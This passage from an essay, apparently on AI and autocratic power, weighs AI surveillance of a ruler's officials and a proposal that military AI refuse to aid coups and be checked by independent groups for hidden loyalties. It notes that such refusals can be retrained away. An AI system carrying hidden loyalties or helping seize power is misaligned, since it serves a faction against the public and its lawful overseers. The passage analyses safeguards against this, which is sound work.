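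The trade-off may also matter less among the ruler's own colleagues, where the drift argument most depends on it. Suppose he watches 200 senior officials, five of whom are plotting. A system with the same low threshold would catch four or five of the plotters and wrongly accuse about two other officials, which many dictators would accept. In practice the system would probably make more mistakes, since there are few past plots to learn from and senior officials know how to hide things. But a ruler who can read all his colleagues' messages has a large advantage over one who has to guess.

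A ruler who relied on AI would come to depend on the engineers who maintain it, the workers who run the power stations that supply it, and the manufacturers of its chips, which few countries can make. These people could also refuse to cooperate, but there would be far fewer of them than there are soldiers and taxpayers, and AI might eventually do some of their work too.

Davidson and his co-authors want armies to use AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, and several independent groups to check those systems for hidden loyalties. AI systems that refused illegal orders would partly replace the protection a country loses when it no longer needs soldiers who can refuse them. But someone has to define an illegal order, and anyone who can retrain the systems can remove the refusal. Generals and legislators would therefore have to insist on such safeguards before handing military work over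 to AI, while the government still needs their cooperation.
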